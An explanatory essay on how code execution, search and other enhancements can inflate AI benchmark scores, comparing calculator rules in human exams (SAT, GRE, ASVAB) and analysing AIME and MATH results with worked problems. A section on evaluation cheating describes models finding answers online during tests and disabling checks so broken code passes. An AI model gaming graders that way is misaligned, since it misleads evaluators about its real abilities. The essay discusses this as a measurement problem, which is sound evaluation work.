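# When tools or extended search make an AI benchmark easy to pass: change the test or restrict the enhancement

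## How an added capability can break a test

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and governments use them to judge, for example, how much a model could help a hacker. The people who write a benchmark assume certain conditions, which they do not always state. They may assume that the model will answer from what it learned in training and will not spend hours on one question. Later models may run code, search the web, try thousands of candidate answers or carry notes from one task to the next. This help makes some hard tests easy, and a high score may then no longer indicate the skill the test was meant to measure. Benchmark writers can respond by changing the test or withholding the help. Both responses have drawbacks, and choosing between them requires understanding what the help did.

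### What a score measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Nobody observes the reasoning itself. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the skill or property that a test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which we can measure directly.

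So someone has to argue from the score to the skill, and the argument can fail. The psychologist Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and not to the test as such, because a score depends on the items, on whoever answers them and on the context. One of the two main threats he named is construct-irrelevant variance: differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. (The other is a test too narrow to cover the skill.)

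A language model's score depends on many settings. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union advise outside testers to record the model's reasoning effort, the number of attempts at each question, the sampling settings, the company serving the model and whether its safeguards were on. The serving company matters because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. The evaluators want every model scored the same way, but they are less strict about how the answers are obtained, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. They use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's abilities through prompts, settings and similar means. A score is therefore incomplete unless it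 is reported with the conditions under which the model was tested.

### The Olympiad under other rules

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao illustrated this point on the social network Mastodon using the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country enters six high-school students, who have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, using pen and paper and without talking to one another. Tao imagined a team leader who changes the format. The leader might allow several days for each problem or rewrite the questions to make them easier. The students might get calculators, computer algebra, textbooks, the internet, or proof assistants, which are programs that check a proof line by line. They might work together, with the leader steering them away from approaches that won't work. Or they might work separately, with the leader submitting only the best of the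 six solutions and quietly withdrawing the team if none is good.

The students still produce the solutions in every version. But Tao thought a team with no guarantee of a bronze medal under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of the others. He concluded that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and how people report its results.

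OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced Olympiad results that same month, each with 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints Tao's post and the conditions each company gave. OpenAI reported two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel, and the company had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on Olympiad questions. The two systems therefore earned the same score under conditions that differed in ways Tao had listed. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the Olympiad's president as saying that the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computation or the absence of human help.

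A sharper case from the same weeks involves Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, in two set-ups. Riehl reports that it produced no completely correct solution in a parallel contest that the website MathArena ran. Mowshowitz relays a claim from other researchers that the same model solved five of the six problems after they added many steps around it. Mowshowitz had not checked how much those steps helped. Evaluators call such surrounding software a harness. It feeds the model its task, manages its memory and gives it tools.

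Mowshowitz accepts Tao's objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. He argues that nearly any high-school student would still score zero with all of the leader's help, so a gold-level result is impressive under any of these formats. That seems right for extra time and teamwork. But he makes exceptions for proof assistants, internet searches and very explicit hints, and evaluators now routinely have to decide whether to allow the first two.

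### Three effects of an enhancement

A capability enhancement is anything people add to a model at test time to let it do more, such as code execution, web search, extra computation or retained memory. Its effect on a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A calculator program, for example, can have three quite different effects.

An added capability can give a model a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without using the skill the question was meant to measure. For example, a question meant to test combinatorial reasoning might ask how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10. A student notices that once the first digit is fixed, the other two must make up the remainder, counts the ways for each first digit, and adds them to get 54. A model with a code interpreter can get the same answer by writing a loop that checks all 900 three-digit numbers.

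An added capability can also remove an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. GSM8K is meant to measure reasoning, but a model that reasons correctly and then makes a multiplication error gets no credit. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, addressed this by giving its model a calculator, which makes the score a better measure of reasoning.

Sometimes using the tool is the skill being tested. A competent programmer repairs faulty software by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. An evaluator who removes code execution from a test of software repair ends up testing something else, perhaps how well a model can guess what a program would do.

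Messick called the effect of an obstacle construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a history test is so hard to read that poor readers fail it despite knowing the history. He called the effect of a shortcut construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. When the tool is part of the skill being tested, the extra points are not irrelevant variance. Messick also warned that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it. People can disagree about the loop in the same way, because it is a valid method if the test measures whether a model can get correct answers to counting problems by any means.

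The examiner can respond to the shortcut in the counting question with redesign or restriction. Redesign means changing the tasks, the scoring or the required output so that the shortcut no longer works, while the enhancement stays available. For example, the examiner could ask for a proof, or for a general formula covering numbers of any length. Restriction means withholding, limiting or forbidding the enhancement while the test stays the same, so the examiner would take the interpreter away.

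Redesigning a test can also deal with obstacles. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues would rather not rely on each tester to supply a calculator, since scores would then vary with the set-up. They suggest that the model answer with a mathematical expression, such as 12 × 37 + 5, and that the scoring program calculate the result, so that models with and without a calculator face the same test.

### How much a shortcut adds

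A simple model gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose that a model can answer a share *s* of the questions by using the skill; call this its true skill. A share *p* of the questions has a shortcut, and the model takes an available shortcut with probability *q*. Without shortcuts it would miss a share 1 − *s*. Shortcuts rescue a fraction *pq* of those misses, so the observed score is

*s* + *pq*(1 − *s*).

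This assumes that every question counts equally and that a shortcut always leads to the right answer. It also assumes that shortcuts are no more common on questions the model would otherwise have missed than on the rest, and that the model is no more likely to use them there.

Suppose half of the questions have a shortcut, so *p* = 0.5. A model with a true skill of 0.60 that takes 90% of the shortcuts (*q* = 0.9) scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.78. A better model, with a true skill of 0.70, takes no shortcuts and scores 0.70, so it ranks below the weaker one. With these two skill levels, the ranking reverses whenever *pq* is above 0.25, which here means the weaker model takes more than half of the shortcuts.

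If both models took shortcuts at the same rate of 0.9, they would score 0.78 and 0.835. The order would still be right, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 5.5, because the weaker model fails more tasks without shortcuts and so gains more from them. Rankings reverse because models use shortcuts at different rates. A written rule against shortcuts may therefore fail to make a comparison fair, since it lowers *q* only for the models that follow it.

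The score depends heavily on which questions have shortcuts. The weaker model scores 0.96 instead of 0.78 if shortcuts cover every question it cannot solve, and gains nothing if they cover only questions it would have got right anyway. Shortcuts can also be unreliable. If the model relies on every shortcut it takes, and each gives the right answer with probability *r*, the score becomes *s* + *pq*(*r* − *s*). A model with a true skill of 0.60 then drops to 0.555 if its shortcuts are right half of the time.

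A successful redesign lowers *p*. Restriction also blocks the shortcuts, but it can lower *s* too if the model was using the tool to get past an obstacle or to exercise the skill. Running the test with and without the tool shows only the total gain, not how much came from shortcuts and how much from help with things the test was never about, such as arithmetic. Finding out requires looking at how the model got its answers, which is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during the test.

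### Leaked answers, fooled graders and the evaluator's intent

Contamination of the training data also inflates scores and is often discussed alongside added capabilities. If a benchmark's questions were on the web when a developer collected text for training, the model may have memorised the answers. It then needs no tool, and cutting off its internet access changes nothing. Fresh questions can expose the problem. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in performance on a new set of problems resembling GSM8K, which they take as a likely sign of contamination. In search-time contamination, by contrast, the model finds the test's questions or answers online during the test. Restriction can stop this because the web access is an enhancement that supplies the shortcut.

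The other problem is that a model can fool the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for trusting a test. Task validity holds if a model succeeds at the task exactly when it has the skill, and outcome validity holds if the grader reports success exactly when the model has succeeded. A shortcut such as the counting loop breaks task validity, because the model completes the task without the skill. A model that switches off the checks in a programming test, so that broken code passes, breaks outcome validity. The remedy in that case is a better grader, and the model may have fooled the old one with only the tools that the task requires.

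In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman class both finding answers during a test and fooling the grader as cheating. They write for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates models for the US government. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators intend a task to measure and how they have implemented it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. According to an accompanying NIST page, what matters for measurement is "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's", so CAISI does not ask whether the model broke an explicit rule, or whether it understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome.

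A model that finds a published solution to a security puzzle, when nobody has told it not to look, may have behaved as a sensible employee would. But its success is still poor evidence that it could break into a system for which no solution exists online. NIST adds that loopholes are unfair because they in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions, which is the same problem as the ranking reversal. CAISI considers a model's willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction an important but separate question.

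Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating by the model's actions. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) says a model cheats if it does something outside the task's scope, or something the rules forbid, to reach its goal by an unintended route. This definition does not imply deceptive intent either. But it includes failed attempts that don't affect the score, which makes sense for people who also want to know how a model will behave in use. CAISI's definition is more useful for deciding whether a score is still meaningful.

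Calling a model's method a shortcut requires a clear idea of what the test was meant to measure, and many benchmarks lack one. In Bean and colleagues' review, about a fifth of the articles didn't define what their benchmark measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were of contested phenomena. If a mathematics test's designers never decided whether checking 900 numbers by computer counts as mathematics, nobody can say whether the model that did so took a shortcut.

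## Calculators and extra time in human examinations

Examiners of people faced the same choice decades before language models had code interpreters, and they changed their minds more than once. College Board, the American non-profit that owns the SAT college-entrance test, also runs Advanced Placement (AP) exams on university-level courses. According to a 2015 history of calculators on the education-technology blog Hack Education, College Board first allowed them in AP Calculus in 1983, banned them a year later as unfair to students who didn't have one, and made them compulsory about a decade after that. The reason for the ban was unrelated to what the exam measured.

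### The SAT's calculator rules

College Board's trustees voted in 1990 to permit calculators on the SAT from spring 1994. *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990) reported that the same revision added mathematics questions that required students to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The trustees' stated aim was better information about students, but the new format also meant that students could not use a calculator to try each printed option on these questions. Hack Education reports that 87% of students brought a calculator in 1994.

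Some of the old SAT questions no longer suited the test because they measured quite different skills once students had a calculator. Lawrence and Dorans (1994) examined such questions in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, which compared the answers of 46,637 students who used calculators with those of 45,765 who did not.

To compare scores on two versions of a test, examiners often include a shared set of questions, called an anchor, in both. Lawrence and Dorans also found that if one group answers the anchor with calculators and the other without, the first group looks more able than it is, and the error carries over into everyone's converted scores. They concluded that both groups must take the anchor under the same condition.

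The next change partly restored the restriction. The redesigned SAT, which College Board's *SAT Suite Assessments Technical Manual* dates to 2015–16, had a mathematics test with one portion that allowed calculators and one that did not. Illinois State Board of Education's *Math Teacher Implementation Guide* explains that students had to show fluency with procedures as well as understanding. In the calculator portion, the device was meant to free students from routine computation so that they could concentrate on applications and reasoning. That portion also tested whether students could judge when to use a calculator. A presentation by the Illinois State Board of Education mentions questions on which using one could slow a student down.

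College Board then dropped the split. Its *Digital SAT Suite Overview* announced a shorter test on computer, with calculators allowed throughout the mathematics section. *SAT Calculator Guide*, from the test-preparation company EPIC Prep, dates the launch to 2023, and District 120's *SAT 10 Prep Spring 2024* (2024), a school-district handout, describes a graphing calculator built into the testing app. College Board said that moving to computers would make the test "easier to take, easier to give and more relevant". The Hechinger Report also pointed to business reasons, since many colleges had made the SAT optional and College Board wanted to cut costs and keep its market. The built-in calculator resolves the 1984 objection, because every student now has one.

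College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* still forbids calculators with computer algebra, which can factor an expression or solve an equation exactly. College Board says they can interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT is meant to test, but don't cause the same problem on AP exams, where it allows them. Even on the SAT, students can use permitted calculators to avoid some algebra. For example, a student with a graphing calculator can plot *x*² − 5*x* + 6 and read off the roots, 2 and 3.

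### What experiments with calculators found

Shortly after the 1994 change, *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell, 1995) reported an experiment on the question. The researchers gave 70 SAT mathematics questions to college-bound students from 275 schools, all in their next-to-last year of high school, and let a random half of the students use calculators. Calculators generally made the questions easier, but they had no effect on some and made others harder. A question's difficulty did not predict whether calculators would affect it, since both the affected and the unaffected questions included easy and hard ones.

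Bridgeman and colleagues also found that calculators made some questions better measures of mathematical reasoning and others worse. This is consistent with a calculator removing an obstacle on some questions and offering a shortcut on others. Men and women gained about equally from calculators, as did white, African American and Asian American students, while Latino students gained slightly more. Students who routinely used calculators on classroom tests had a relative advantage when they could use one on this test.

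A later and larger experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Before adding a calculator to the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, the testing organisation ETS invited people who had just taken the exam in autumn 2003 to answer extra questions. *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, by Bridgeman, Cline and Levin, reports that 13,159 volunteers each took one of six sets of 28 questions, with or without a simple on-screen calculator. The share of correct answers differed between the two conditions by no more than two percentage points on 109 of the 168 questions, and by more than five on only 15. With the calculator, average scores rose from 642 to 654 for men and from 563 to 574 for women, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

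The effect was small because ETS writes GRE questions that call for little calculation. The hard ones are hard for conceptual reasons, and most people get the easy ones right without help. The gains were greatest on questions of medium difficulty. Three experienced test developers had predicted fairly accurately which questions a calculator would affect. On the questions they picked, it typically added three or four percentage points. In terms of the model above, the question writers had kept *p*, the share of questions with a shortcut, close to zero.

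The same experiment shows that comparing people who use a tool with people who don't can be misleading. On one question, 71% of those who switched the calculator on answered correctly, against 27% of those who had it but left it off. Much of this gap may have come from ability, because the users had scored far higher on the real exam an hour or so earlier, 657 against 567. Only a comparison of the randomly split groups gives a fair estimate of the calculator's effect.

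Estimates can also go out of date. In 2003, on 86 of the 168 questions, fewer than a fifth of the volunteers with a calculator used it. *Calculator Use on the GRE revised General Test Quantitative Reasoning Measure*, by Attali, reports that by autumn 2012, a year after the revised GRE had made the calculator standard, test-takers were using it on about 75% of questions. The questions had changed too, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a trial with people new to a tool may reveal little about its effect once they are used to it.

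Calculators also made little difference to most questions in AP Calculus. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations* found a substantial improvement on only 3 of 40 questions in the exam's first section. But students without calculators gave answers that were more consistent with one another, which usually means a more reliable score. Calculators that could draw graphs or take derivatives were associated with better results than plain scientific ones, so the type of calculator allowed also mattered.

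### Why the American military kept its ban

More than a million people a year take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which the American military uses to select recruits and assign them to jobs. The test has never allowed calculators. *The Use of Calculators on the ASVAB* (2018), by the Office of People Analytics, the Defense Department office responsible for the test, explains why, starting with the example of finding the square root of 27/3. A recruit without a calculator must divide first and then recognise that the square root of 9 is 3, whereas a recruit with one can get the answer without knowing the arithmetic. Some military jobs still require calculation by hand in the field, so allowing calculators would stop the test from measuring the skill it is meant to measure.

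The office also points out that a redesign would require its staff to write specifications for new questions, review the old ones, try questions out with calculators, link the new scores to the old scale, test a representative national sample and set new time limits. The military wants to compare today's recruits with earlier ones, so the statisticians would adjust the new scale until a score meant the same thing with or without a calculator. This adjustment would cancel any general improvement in scores.

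Two of the office's other arguments, that calculators slow people down and that they may favour the more able, are weaker. Bridgeman and colleagues found that time pressure was about the same with and without calculators, and GRE volunteers who had one tended to answer faster. In the GRE experiment, there was also no significant sign that the benefit depended on ability. In Canada, Berry (2024) tested 254 recruits on a military problem-solving test, with and without calculators. Several questions became easier with calculators, but scores agreed with other measures of cognitive ability about equally well in both conditions. Recruiters most need to know whether scores with calculators still relate to outside measures of performance, and the evidence on that was mixed.

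British examiners restricted calculators for a different reason. The Independent's *Examiners limit calculator use in school maths tests* reports that government advisers barred them from one of two mathematics papers for 11-year-olds because they feared the devices were lowering standards. They worried about what children would stop learning. An examination rule can change what children learn as well as what the examination measures, because schools teach what examiners ask for.

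### Extra time and the differential boost

Examiners also give some aids to only some test-takers. When the SAT still had a no-calculator portion, State of Connecticut's *About Desmos Calculator* told schools that some students had approval to use a basic four-function calculator on it. Extra time for students with disabilities is a more familiar example. Specialists call such changes accommodations and need a way to tell a fair one from an unfair advantage.

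One common test is differential boost, which an aid passes if it helps people held back by an irrelevant obstacle much more than it helps everyone else. A stricter version requires that the others gain nothing. Suppose extra time raises the average score of students with a reading disability from 50 to 65, and the average score of other students from 70 to 72. If the exam is meant to measure knowledge of history, slow reading was probably keeping the first group from showing what they knew. If both groups had gained 15 points, the time limit would have been holding everyone back, and giving extra time only to the first group would be unfair to the second.

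The SAT seems to fit the first pattern. Bridgeman (2012), writing for ETS, calls it a common but false belief that extra time on the SAT substantially raises scores, but accepts that students with disabilities may improve significantly. That supports giving those students extra time if the SAT is not meant to measure speed. A test for a job that requires quick calculation would be meant to measure it.

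But a differential boost can't show by itself that an aid is fair, because shortcuts also add more to weaker scores, as in the simple model above. If a shortcut gives a person the right answer to 45% of the questions they would otherwise miss, someone with a true skill of 0.4 gains 27 points out of 100 and someone with a true skill of 0.8 gains only 9, although neither has shown any more skill. Judging whether the aid is fair still requires someone to decide what the test is for.

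The problem is most severe with calculators for students with dyscalculia, a condition that makes basic arithmetic unusually difficult. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A unified factor-analytic approach to the detection of item and test bias*, note that both the disability and its remedy seem closely tied to the skill being measured. They studied a 34-question state mathematics test taken by roughly 70,000 students, about 8% of whom were allowed calculators. They tested for bias by checking whether students of equal overall ability did equally well on each question, but did not measure how much calculators raised scores. Questions that could be solved with plain arithmetic were slightly easier for the students with calculators. Those students still averaged 13.4 correct answers, against 22.9 for the others. The calculators therefore did not distort scores much on this test, perhaps because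 few questions tested only arithmetic.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, leave room for this kind of judgement. Passages quoted by the Office of People Analytics say that departures from the standard procedure "may be inappropriate" if they change the construct, make scores hard to compare or give some people an unfair advantage. They also call fairness "a fundamental validity issue". The military office reads this as a case for keeping its calculator ban. That case is good for a test whose questions assume no calculator, but it gives no reason to oppose a test that examiners have written and standardised with calculators from the start.

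### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of this also applies to AI benchmarks. The same tool can spoil one question and improve the next, so allowing or banning it for the whole test will be wrong for some questions. Comparing one model's score with tools to another's without them repeats the mistake that Lawrence and Dorans warned about. There is also an equivalent of the differential boost. If one model has trouble with the required answer format, relaxing the format should help that model a lot and the others hardly at all.

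Evaluating AI is easier in some ways. Bridgeman and colleagues needed to split students randomly into two halves because having seen a question can affect how a student answers it the second time. An evaluator can run the same model with and without a tool, as long as the model keeps no memory of the first run. Redesigning the test is also cheaper because nobody has to recruit a national sample, although old scores are hard to convert to the new test's scale once a developer has withdrawn the old models.

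The comparison fails because it is harder to say what counts as an aid for an AI system than for a student. Students all have human bodies and sit in similar halls, so an invigilator who takes away a calculator knows roughly what they have left. AI systems have no such common baseline. One developer may train a model to work through arithmetic in writing, and another may train its model to use a code interpreter. Taking away the interpreter then penalises the second model for a design choice. Berry found something similar among the Canadian recruits, where those who depended more on calculators tended to do better with one and worse without. But the recruits had broadly similar schooling, whereas developers can make a model as dependent on a tool as they like.

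A calculator also performs only a few known operations, which helps to explain why the GRE's developers could predict which questions it would affect. A model with a code interpreter can write a new program for each question, so developers of a mathematics test have far less basis for such predictions.

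## Code execution on competition mathematics

In 2023, people who forecast AI progress disagreed over whether to count a new record on MATH, a benchmark of short-answer problems from mathematics competitions. The best score at the end of June was 69.6%. Researchers then reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that lets the model write Python programs, run them and read the output.

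### The dispute over the MATH record

A member of the team that built MATH argued that the new score should not count, because many mathematics contests disqualify anyone who uses a calculator or a script. Contest writers had assumed that people would work by hand. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for instance, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and for many problems a program can try all thousand. The problem then tests whether the model can write a simple script and measures very little of its problem-solving. The MATH team had also collected its human scores without calculators, so those scores were not comparable with GPT-4's.

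The person who raised this objection did not oppose tools in general and would have allowed calculators on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, because many of the exams it draws on permit them. Contests that allow calculators could also have supplied the questions for a mathematics benchmark, but they had far fewer good ones.

The trouble arose partly because the rule was hard to find. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) invited predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Someone specified the calculator ban in a comment there in early 2022, but another participant in the 2023 argument saw nothing in the question's text that ruled out Code Interpreter. A bet on the same benchmark, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoided this problem by including the words "using a no-calculator rule" in its terms.

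The people who wanted to count the score had two better arguments than the lack of a rule against running code. One was that a benchmark exists to show what AI can do, and that forbidding AI to use symbolic logic will not make it safe. The MATH team member replied that the ban implied no view about safety. Its purpose was to measure and forecast problem-solving, and the questions are much less informative about that when a model can run a Python script.

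The other argument was that the ban is arbitrary, because a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a neural network could in theory contain a part that works as a calculator. The reply was that people also calculate in their heads, and an exam that bans calculators does not ban mental arithmetic. A network with an external tool is different enough from one without it that a rule can separate them.

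I̶n̶ practice the amount of calculation matters more than where it happens.

A model that works only in text has to write out its steps, and a tester may cap the length of its answer. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from recent competitions, set the limit at 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A short Python loop can carry out hundreds of millions of steps, far more than a model could write within that limit even if its arithmetic were perfect.

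Barnett's question closed on 1 January 2025 with a best score of 94.8%. By then the disputed 84.3% mattered little as a record, but developers had begun to report scores for models using Python on harder contests.

### One AIME problem solved in two ways

Problem 15 of the first 2025 AIME paper shows how much of a contestant's work a script can replace. Contestants have to count the ordered triples of positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, none larger than 3⁶ = 729, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187, and give the last three digits of the total.

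The crudest program uses three nested loops to check all 729³ = 387,420,489 triples, which a computer can do in minutes. A slightly better one first lists the remainder that each cube leaves on division by 2,187. For each pair of cubes, it then looks up how many third cubes would complete a multiple:

```python
from collections import Counter

cubes = [a**3 % 3**7 for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1)]
count = Counter(cubes)
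total = sum(count[-(x + y) % 3**7] for x in cubes for y in cubes)
print(total, total % 1000)    # 885735 735
```

This takes about half a million look-ups and gives the answer, 735, almost at once.

A contestant working by hand can start with the remainders cubes leave when divided by 9. The cube of a multiple of 3 leaves 0, and every other cube leaves 1 or 8. Three such remainders add up to a multiple of 9 only if all are 0 or if they are 0, 1 and 8. So either exactly one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, or all of them are.

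If only *c* is a multiple of 3, there are 243 choices for *c* and 486 for *b*, and each pair requires *a*³ to leave one particular remainder on division by 3⁷. If *a* and *d* are not multiples of 3 and their cubes leave the same remainder, then 3⁷ divides the difference of the cubes, (*a* − *d*)(*a*² + *ad* + *d*²). The second bracket is divisible by 3 but not by 9, so *a* − *d* must be a multiple of 3⁶, which is impossible for two different numbers between 1 and 3⁶. The cubes of the 486 possible values of *a* therefore leave 486 different remainders. Only 486 remainders are available, because each must leave 1 or 8 on division by 9, so every remainder occurs exactly once and each choice of *b* and *c* has exactly one matching *a*. Since *a* or *b* could be the multiple of 3 instead of *c*, this case contributes 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.

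If all three numbers are multiples of 3, they can be written as 3*x*, 3*y* and 3*z*, with *x*, *y* and *z* no larger than 243. The sum of their cubes is 27(*x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³), so *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ must be a multiple of 81. This depends only on the remainders of *x*, *y* and *z* on division by 27. The earlier argument gives 3 × 9 × 18 = 486 valid triples of remainders with exactly one multiple of 3. If all three remainders are multiples of 3, dividing each by 3 must leave numbers whose sum is a multiple of 3, which gives 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 more triples, for a total of 729. Each remainder occurs nine times among the numbers up to 243, so this case contributes 729 × 9³ = 531,441 triples.

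The total is 354,294 + 531,441 = 885,735, and the answer is again 735.

The nested loops show that whoever wrote them understood the question and can program. The look-up table also shows some knowledge of remainders. A contestant working by hand has to find the right cases and prove that each remainder occurs once, which is presumably why the problem came last on the paper.

If the problem is changed so that the limit is 3⁶⁰ and the sum must be a multiple of 3⁶¹, neither program will ever finish. The argument by hand still works, because the case with three multiples of 3 reduces to a smaller version of the same problem. For a limit of 3³ᵐ and a multiple of 3³ᵐ⁺¹, the argument gives (2*m* + 1) × 3⁶ᵐ⁻¹ triples, or 41 × 3¹¹⁹ for the enlarged problem, where *m* = 20.

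But a model with Python could run the look-up program for limits of 3³, 3⁶ and 3⁹. The totals are 3 × 3⁵, 5 × 3¹¹ and 7 × 3¹⁷, and a model good at spotting patterns could guess the rest without proving anything. The examiner would have to decide whether to count that as a shortcut or as legitimate mathematics.

### AIME scores with and without Python

OpenAI (2025) reported that, with a Python interpreter, its small model o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and its larger model o3 scored 98.4%. These are averages for single attempts. When OpenAI took the most common of eight answers to each problem, both models got every problem right. The company said that access to a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty of the AIME exam" and that the results should not be compared with those of models without tools. It reasonably presented the results as evidence of how well the models use tools.

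*MathArena* reports that without Python, o4-mini scored 91.7% on the same contest and o3 scored 89.2%, both above the 84.4% that marked the top 1% of human entrants. If these figures are comparable with OpenAI's, Python eliminated about 94% of o4-mini's errors and 85% of o3's. Those percentages would equal *pq* in the simple model above only if Python provided a shortcut in every one of these cases and never merely corrected an arithmetic slip.

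Scores this high also make models hard to tell apart. OpenAI later published results with tools for two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one scored 98.7% on the 2025 AIME and the larger one 97.9%, a gap of 0.8 points on a test where each of the 30 problems is worth about 3.3. Without tools, the larger model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the smaller one scored 71.5%.

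In July 2025 the developer xAI also reported scores with Python for its model Grok 4 on AIME and on HMMT, a harder high-school tournament. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a review by the research group Epoch AI that xAI paid for but did not control, advised readers to disregard these scores because the problems are meant to be solved by hand and were not designed to be hard for someone who can write code. Its example was the problem about cubes, one of only four among the 105 problems in three contest benchmarks that no model had yet solved without tools.

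Taking Python away does not guarantee that a model will reason as the examiner hoped. Another 2025 AIME problem takes the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4, rotates it by 60 degrees about the origin and asks where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Epoch AI found that models write down the equation of the rotated curve, substitute one equation into the other and solve

3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.

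A clever contestant notices that the parabola is symmetric about the *y*-axis, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3*x*. The intersection point must lie on that line, so the problem reduces to solving *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0.

On an HMMT problem about random points in a hexagon, Grok 4 likewise used a quadruple integral, while the official solution builds up from triangles and rectangles. Epoch AI considered this a legitimate solution but doubted that a person would have time for it in the contest. The time limit is partly why people look for insight, and a model that calculates quickly and rarely makes mistakes needs it less. Banning code would still allow a model to work through long calculations in its reasoning.

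By late 2026 the strongest models were proving open research conjectures, and scores on a high-school contest with numerical answers could no longer show which of them was better at mathematics, with or without Python.

### Problems meant to stay hard with a computer

One way to redesign the test is to keep Python available but choose problems that Python alone is not enough to solve. Epoch AI took this approach with FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems introduced in 2024. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, but the problem writers tried to make the answers hard to find by guessing or simple search.

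*MathArena* objects that benchmarks of this kind still reward a final answer, which a model may reach by recognising a pattern or trying possibilities. It also objects that FrontierMath is private, so outsiders cannot verify the results. Keeping the problems private keeps the answers out of training data, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the writers' claim that a script won't solve them.

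Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built *MATHCONSTRUCT*, a benchmark whose problems ask for a mathematical object instead of a number. They published the problems and tested them against brute-force search, which tries very many candidates until one fits. One problem, adapted from a university contest, asks for a 10 × 10 grid of numbers with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank (the number of independent rows) of at most 3. Almost any grid filled at random has rank 10, so blind search is hopeless. One solution puts (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j*. This equals *i*² − 2*ij* + *j*², a sum of three terms that each form a grid of rank 1, so the total rank is at most 3 for a grid of any size.

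A program can easily check such an object even when finding it is hard. The problems also have adjustable numbers, such as the size of the grid, and the researchers count a problem as robustly solved only if the model gets every variation right. A person who has seen the general idea can solve all the variations with little trouble.

The team read about 3,500 problems from 20 competitions, selected 158 and kept 126. Authors had to confirm that a person could solve each one with pen and paper. The researchers then used a model with code execution to look for problems that could be solved by brute force, and revised those or changed their numbers. Small cases were a particular risk. For example, a 2 × 2 grid cannot have a rank above 2, so the condition on rank excludes nothing at that size.

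On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o solved 6.4% of problems when told to use brute force, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8.1%. Most of these successes involved real reasoning or luck. The scores rose to 10.8% and 16.7% when the models could solve small cases by brute force and generalise from them, which is how a model might guess the formula for the enlarged AIME problem. Balunović and colleagues kept the problems solved this way because they regard finding such patterns as meaningful reasoning, and it is useful that they recorded this decision about what the benchmark should measure.

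Ordinary access to Python, with up to four runs per problem, roughly doubled most models' accuracy at about five times the cost. Better reasoning helped far more on these problems. The best score with code was 17.5%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, reached 53.8% without it.

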